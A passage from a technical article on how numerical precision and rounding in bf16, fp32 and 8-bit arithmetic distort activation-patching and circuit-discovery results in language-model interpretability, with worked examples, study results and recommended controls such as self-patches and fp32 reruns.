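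KL thresholds are also more sensitive to rounding than the small KL divergences in earlier sections suggest. Those divergences compare two nearly identical outputs, where the effect of a logit error is proportional to its square. A partly pruned model already differs from the full one. If the full model's probabilities are p_k and the pruned model's are q_k, small logit errors e_k in the pruned model change the KL divergence by about

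Σ_k (q_k − p_k) e_k,

which is proportional to the error itself.

If the full model gives two tokens 80% and 20%, and the pruned model gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.09 nats. Rounding logits near 20 to bf16 changes this value by about 0.010 nats on a typical prompt. ACDC compares two such values, one with the edge and one without it, so the error in the comparison is about 0.014 nats, or 14 times the lowest threshold. Averaging over about 200 prompts reduces the standard error to 0.001. In fp32, which Wang and colleagues used for unmodified ACDC, the same error is about 0.0000002 nats.

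Wrongly keeping or removing one edge can also affect later decisions, because ACDC tests each remaining edge in the graph left by the earlier ones. If two runs differ on one borderline edge, their final circuits may therefore differ in several places.

### Errors that cancel

Some numerical errors disappear when a researcher subtracts one run from another. Let f(x) be the exact output for an activation x, and let g(x) be the stack's error. If the patch changes x to x′, the measured effect is

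[f(x′) − f(x)] + [g(x′) − g(x)].

An error that is the same in both runs, such as a constant added to every logit, cancels completely. An error that varies smoothly with the input mostly cancels when the patch is small. For instance, a bug that makes every logit 1% too large changes a shift of 0.03 to only 0.0303.

Rounding errors after the patch behave differently because a slight change in the input can change them abruptly. By the earlier estimate for successive matrix multiplications, a few changed entries can alter hundreds of others within a few operations. The two runs then have largely separate rounding errors in the remaining layers.

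Everything the model computes before the patch can still match bit for bit, including rounding errors, if both runs use a deterministic stack and the same batch shape, kernels and position in the batch. For example, if the researcher patches the last token after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, both runs have identical activations up to that point.

### Activations from another batch size or engine

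To save time, a researcher may record the clean activations in large batches and patch them into single prompts later. Each saved activation then equals x_clean + η, where η is the numerical difference between running the prompt in a batch and running it alone. In Khatri's bf16 measurements, η was about 1% of the activation's length.

The effect of η on the output depends on its direction. Suppose the clean and corrupted activations differ by 20% of their length, and replacing one with the other closes the whole gap of 3.0. If η points in the direction of that difference, it shifts the result by 0.15, five times the effect of the 1% component. If η is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, about 1/64 of its length lies along that direction, and the shift is about 0.002. Khatri found that the noise tends to be larger in the directions in which the activations vary most, with a median rank correlation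 of 0.88, so the real shift may be well above 0.002.

Noise especially affects patches on components that barely respond to the change of prompt. Their clean and corrupted activations are almost equal, so the true patch is tiny, but the noise η is proportional to the whole activation. The measured patch can therefore be mostly noise.

Patching the tokens before the first difference between two prompts can reveal numerical noise. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" share their first three words. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations for those words should be identical in both runs, and patching them should change nothing. If the saved activations come from a run with a different batch size, these patches can have an effect, which is entirely numerical noise.

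Using two engines creates the same problem, often with a larger η. If the researcher records clean activations in vLLM and patches them into Transformers, the patch includes every difference between the engines up to that layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, it may include the output of different experts. One partial remedy is to record both prompts in the fast engine and add only their difference:

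x_patched = x_corrupted (Transformers) + [x_clean (vLLM) − x_corrupted (vLLM)].

This removes the part of the mismatch that is the same for both prompts. The rest still affects the result, so it is safer to record and patch in the same engine with the same batch shape.

### Circuit discovery in 8 bits

Wang and colleagues tested how number formats affect circuit discovery. They ran ACDC on GPT-2 and two smaller models, using tasks with known circuits. In one task, indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The score is again an AUC, which here measures how well ACDC separates edges in the known circuit from the others.

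When change was measured by KL divergence, converting all weights and activations from 32 to 8 bits reduced the AUC for this task from 0.98 to 0.53, barely better than chance. For a task about completing program documentation, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.47. The 8-bit format had four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Small differences can round to zero because the format's smallest normal number, 2^-6 (about 0.016), is larger than many ACDC thresholds. Swamping can also erase small contributions to the residual stream, since neighbouring numbers near 16 are 2 apart in this format. An edge whose measured effect is zero falls below every threshold, even if it belongs to the circuit.

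The PAHQ method keeps the attention head under test in fp32, the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in bf16. This raised the AUC to 0.96 on the name task and 0.89 on the documentation task. It also shortened a search from 99 minutes with ordinary ACDC to 21 minutes. Low precision was therefore acceptable in most of the network as long as the component under test stayed in fp32.

In a separate comparison on the name task, the AUC was 0.61 with 4 bits, 0.93 with 8 and 0.96 with 16. This suggests that 16-bit arithmetic is often good enough to recover the known circuits of small models. The AUC summarizes all edges and thresholds, so it does not show whether every borderline edge stays the same. Wang and colleagues did not vary the batch size or the engine in these tests, and they acknowledge having little theory to explain why the precise signal survives the less precise layers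 after it.

### Interactions between two patches

An interaction is the part of two patches' joint effect that their separate effects do not explain. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan et al., 2026) argues that interactions indicate when a conclusion depends on the prompt and when ranking components one at a time will miss a mechanism that only a search over combinations can find.

Measuring an interaction takes four runs. If y₀₀ is the unpatched output, y₁₀ and y₀₁ are the outputs with one patch each, and y₁₁ is the output with both, the interaction is

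I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀.

Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.50 without patches, 0.40 with patch A, 0.45 with patch B and 0.33 with both. Adding the two separate effects would give 0.35, so the interaction is −0.02. An error of 0.005 in each of the four outputs could hide it completely.

Fujisawa (2026), in *Finite Interaction Lens*, studied this problem in Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. Two patches, A and B, each changed the model's representation of one image region, at eight evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 1. Combining every strength of A with every strength of B gave 64 runs and 49 interactions. The outputs were the probabilities of four colour words and of everything else.

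Fujisawa's method splits the input to a matrix multiplication into four parts:

H_ij = H₀₀ + A_i + B_j + C_ij.

H₀₀ is the unpatched input, A_i and B_j are the changes from each patch alone, and C_ij is what remains when both are present. The method multiplies A_i and B_j by the weights once, in higher precision, and reuses the results in every run that needs them, but it multiplies C_ij in bf16.

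Reusing the results makes their errors cancel. If the four parts have errors e₀, e_A, e_B and e_C, the error in the interaction is

(e₀ + e_A + e_B + e_C) − (e₀ + e_A) − (e₀ + e_B) + e₀ = e_C.

If the program instead rounds the complete input separately in each run, the four errors have no such structure and generally do not cancel. The computed interaction can therefore be inaccurate even when the results for each patch alone are accurate.

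The errors e_A and e_B cancel exactly only in the matrix multiplication, and only if splitting and recombining the inputs adds no error. Part of them returns after the next nonlinear function. Fujisawa proves that this part is limited by how much the other patch changes the input, whereas e_C passes through directly.

The experiments applied the method to two matrix multiplications in one feed-forward block and compared the results with an fp32 run. In the main control, the runs with a single patch had the same higher precision, but the program computed each joint run independently in bf16. "Three-product bf16" splits each number into a bf16 value and a bf16 remainder and adds up to three products. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an interaction, in millionths of a probability, was:

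| Method | 16 synthetic image sets | 4 photographs | 24 region pairs in 4 other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 in all patched runs | 28 | 91 | 73 |
| Control: higher precision for single patches only | 22 | 88 | 63 |
| Fujisawa's method | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Three-product bf16 in all patched runs | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| fp32 with a different execution schedule | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The method reduced the mean squared error relative to the control by 94.4% on the synthetic images and by 99.85% and 99.35% on the two sets of photographs. It improved all 16 synthetic sets, all eight photographs and all 24 region pairs. But in each photograph study, one image accounted for at least 94% of the absolute improvement. Using three-product bf16 for every run was even more accurate and took about the same time.

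Cancellation also explains only part of the improvement in the final output, where the errors of the individual runs became smaller but the cancellation between them did not become stronger. One possible reason is that C_ij is often smaller than the complete change, so rounding it causes a smaller error. Fujisawa notes that the experiments do not separate this explanation from the effect of sharing.

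The extra accuracy did not change any decision that Fujisawa tested. One task was to find the combination of strengths with the largest interaction for each pairing of the 16 synthetic sets and five outputs. Ordinary bf16 gave the same answer as fp32 in all 80 cases. The other task was to find which of six region pairs in a photograph interacted most strongly, and bf16 again gave the correct answer for all four photographs. In the first task, the gap between the best and second-best candidates was typically 38 times the largest gap that rounding could have reversed.

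These results are reassuring for ordinary bf16, but they cover a narrow case. Only one feed-forward block used reduced precision, and the rest of the model ran in fp32. All the test images had also been used in developing the method. A complete bf16 model would have larger errors because it rounds in every layer. Even with a single block in bf16, one image that Fujisawa checked separately had a probability error of 0.008.

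Fp32 also has a noise floor. When Fujisawa's program computed the same patched state separately for different region pairs, the copies differed in 91 of 116 groups, by up to 0.0000018. According to Fujisawa, Yash Baligar's *Float32-Induced Distortion in Activation Patching* (2026) identifies floating-point floors in measurements of pair interactions and argues for higher-precision references.

Rounding error matters most for weak patches. If a researcher reduces both patches to a fraction t of their full strength, the interaction typically shrinks to t² of its size, while the rounding error stays about the same. An interaction of 0.01 logits at full strength becomes 0.000001 at 1% strength, which is about half an fp32 step for logits near 20, so measuring it would require fp64.

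### Controls for a patching experiment

A researcher can measure numerical noise with the same code that performs the patches.

| Control | Expected change in the output | Problems that it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Write a run's own activation back | Exactly zero | Variation between runs, rounding of saved activations, an edit that changes the kernels |
| Write back the same prompt's activation from another batch size or engine | Small | Noise in patches that use saved activations |
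| Patch tokens before the first difference between the prompts | Exactly zero | A mismatch between the clean and corrupted runs |
| Repeat top and borderline patches in fp32 | Close to the original effect | Effects that come from rounding |

The self-patch in the first row replaces an activation with its own saved copy. If the output changes, the stack may be nondeterministic, or the code may have rounded the copy when saving it. For example, if a fused kernel normalizes the unrounded residual sum but stores a rounded copy, writing that copy back changes the output even in a deterministic stack. The edit can also change how the model runs, such as by splitting a compiled section into separate operations. The remedy is to use the self-patched run as the baseline, because it goes through the same code as the real patches.

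A researcher would also see a result of zero if the edit never reached the model. The researcher should therefore overwrite the activation with something very different in another run and confirm that the output changes.

A successful self-patch shows that the experiment is repeatable, but does not measure its noise floor. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) gives an example from another field, neural networks that predict solutions to problems such as power-grid planning. Leaving the input unchanged gave exactly the same output in all 3,456 trials, but changing the number of processor threads from one to six changed the average output for the same problem by up to 0.0000002.

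Researchers can measure this noise with a self-patch, replacing an activation with the same activation computed on the same prompt at a different batch size. The true effect is zero, so any change in the output is numerical. They should repeat the self-patch over many prompts and record the average and spread of the changes. The average estimates any systematic error, which more prompts would not remove, and the spread shows how many prompts the experiment needs. For mixture-of-experts models, recording the largest changes is also useful, because a different choice of expert can occasionally cause a large error.

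When scanning many components, the researcher can run this control on each one and note the largest apparent effect. A real patch whose effect is no larger than that is a weak candidate. Using the largest effect as the threshold accounts for the number of components without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. If the experiment uses the same batch shape throughout and saves nothing from other configurations, the control overstates the noise from saved activations. In that case, repeating the whole experiment at another batch size gives a better estimate.

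The fp32 check should cover the strongest components, those near the threshold and a few random ones that the scan rejected, because checking only the strongest would miss real effects hidden by rounding. Both runs and all saved activations need to be in fp32, with TF32 turned off. According to PyTorch, even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can change it under TF32. TF32 is on by default for convolutions, which many image models use in their first layer.

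As in the fp64 check for bugs, only rounding effects should shrink as the precision increases. The power-grid study found a clear separation between real and rounding differences. Its largest rounding difference in fp32 was 0.00000018, its smallest real difference was 0.0000146, and the real differences changed by at most 0.022% between fp32 and fp64. Patching effects in bf16 may not separate as clearly, because the rounding errors are much larger.

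The same study set its numerical floors before running the audit. Researchers who use patching could do the same, so that they don't choose the floor after seeing which components it would exclude. They might then report "a shift of 0.030 logits, with a standard error of 0.008 over 200 prompts and a numerical floor of 0.004", followed by the number format, batch sizes and engine.

### When rounding is negligible

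In many experiments, rounding is a minor source of error. A component that closes half of a 3.0 gap shifts the logit difference by 1.5, or 12 bf16 steps. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) report in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* that attention heads in the final layer alone were enough for full performance on ordinary exponentiation in their small model. Rounding is very unlikely to produce or hide an effect of that size.

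Differences between prompts are also often larger than rounding errors. Suppose a component's average shift is 0.03, but its true shift varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without rounding error, the average reaches two standard errors after 400 prompts. Independent rounding errors with a standard deviation of 0.072 raise this to 424. An experiment with enough prompts to average out the variation between them therefore needs few extra prompts to average out random rounding error. The usual standard error across prompts already includes this error, so the researcher does not have to add it separately.

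Noise falls further when the patched and unpatched runs share their batch shape, kernels and earlier activations, because much of the error then cancels before any averaging. The results for 16-bit circuit discovery and for Fujisawa's selection tasks suggest that ordinary bf16 is adequate for many conclusions.

These arguments are weaker for case studies of a single prompt, for interactions, and for components close to a threshold. They do not apply to systematic errors from a second engine, which standard errors across prompts would not reveal.

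There is no direct evidence on this last problem, because none of these studies ran the same patching experiment in two engines, or at two batch sizes, and compared the effects. Wang and colleagues changed the number format, Fujisawa changed the arithmetic in one block, and Khatri varied the batch size but did not patch anything. The estimates for saved activations therefore combine measured activation noise with assumptions about how it affects the output. A direct test could take a known circuit, repeat every patch in an eager fp32 reference, in bf16 at several batch sizes, and in a serving engine, and count how many components change rank or cross the threshold.
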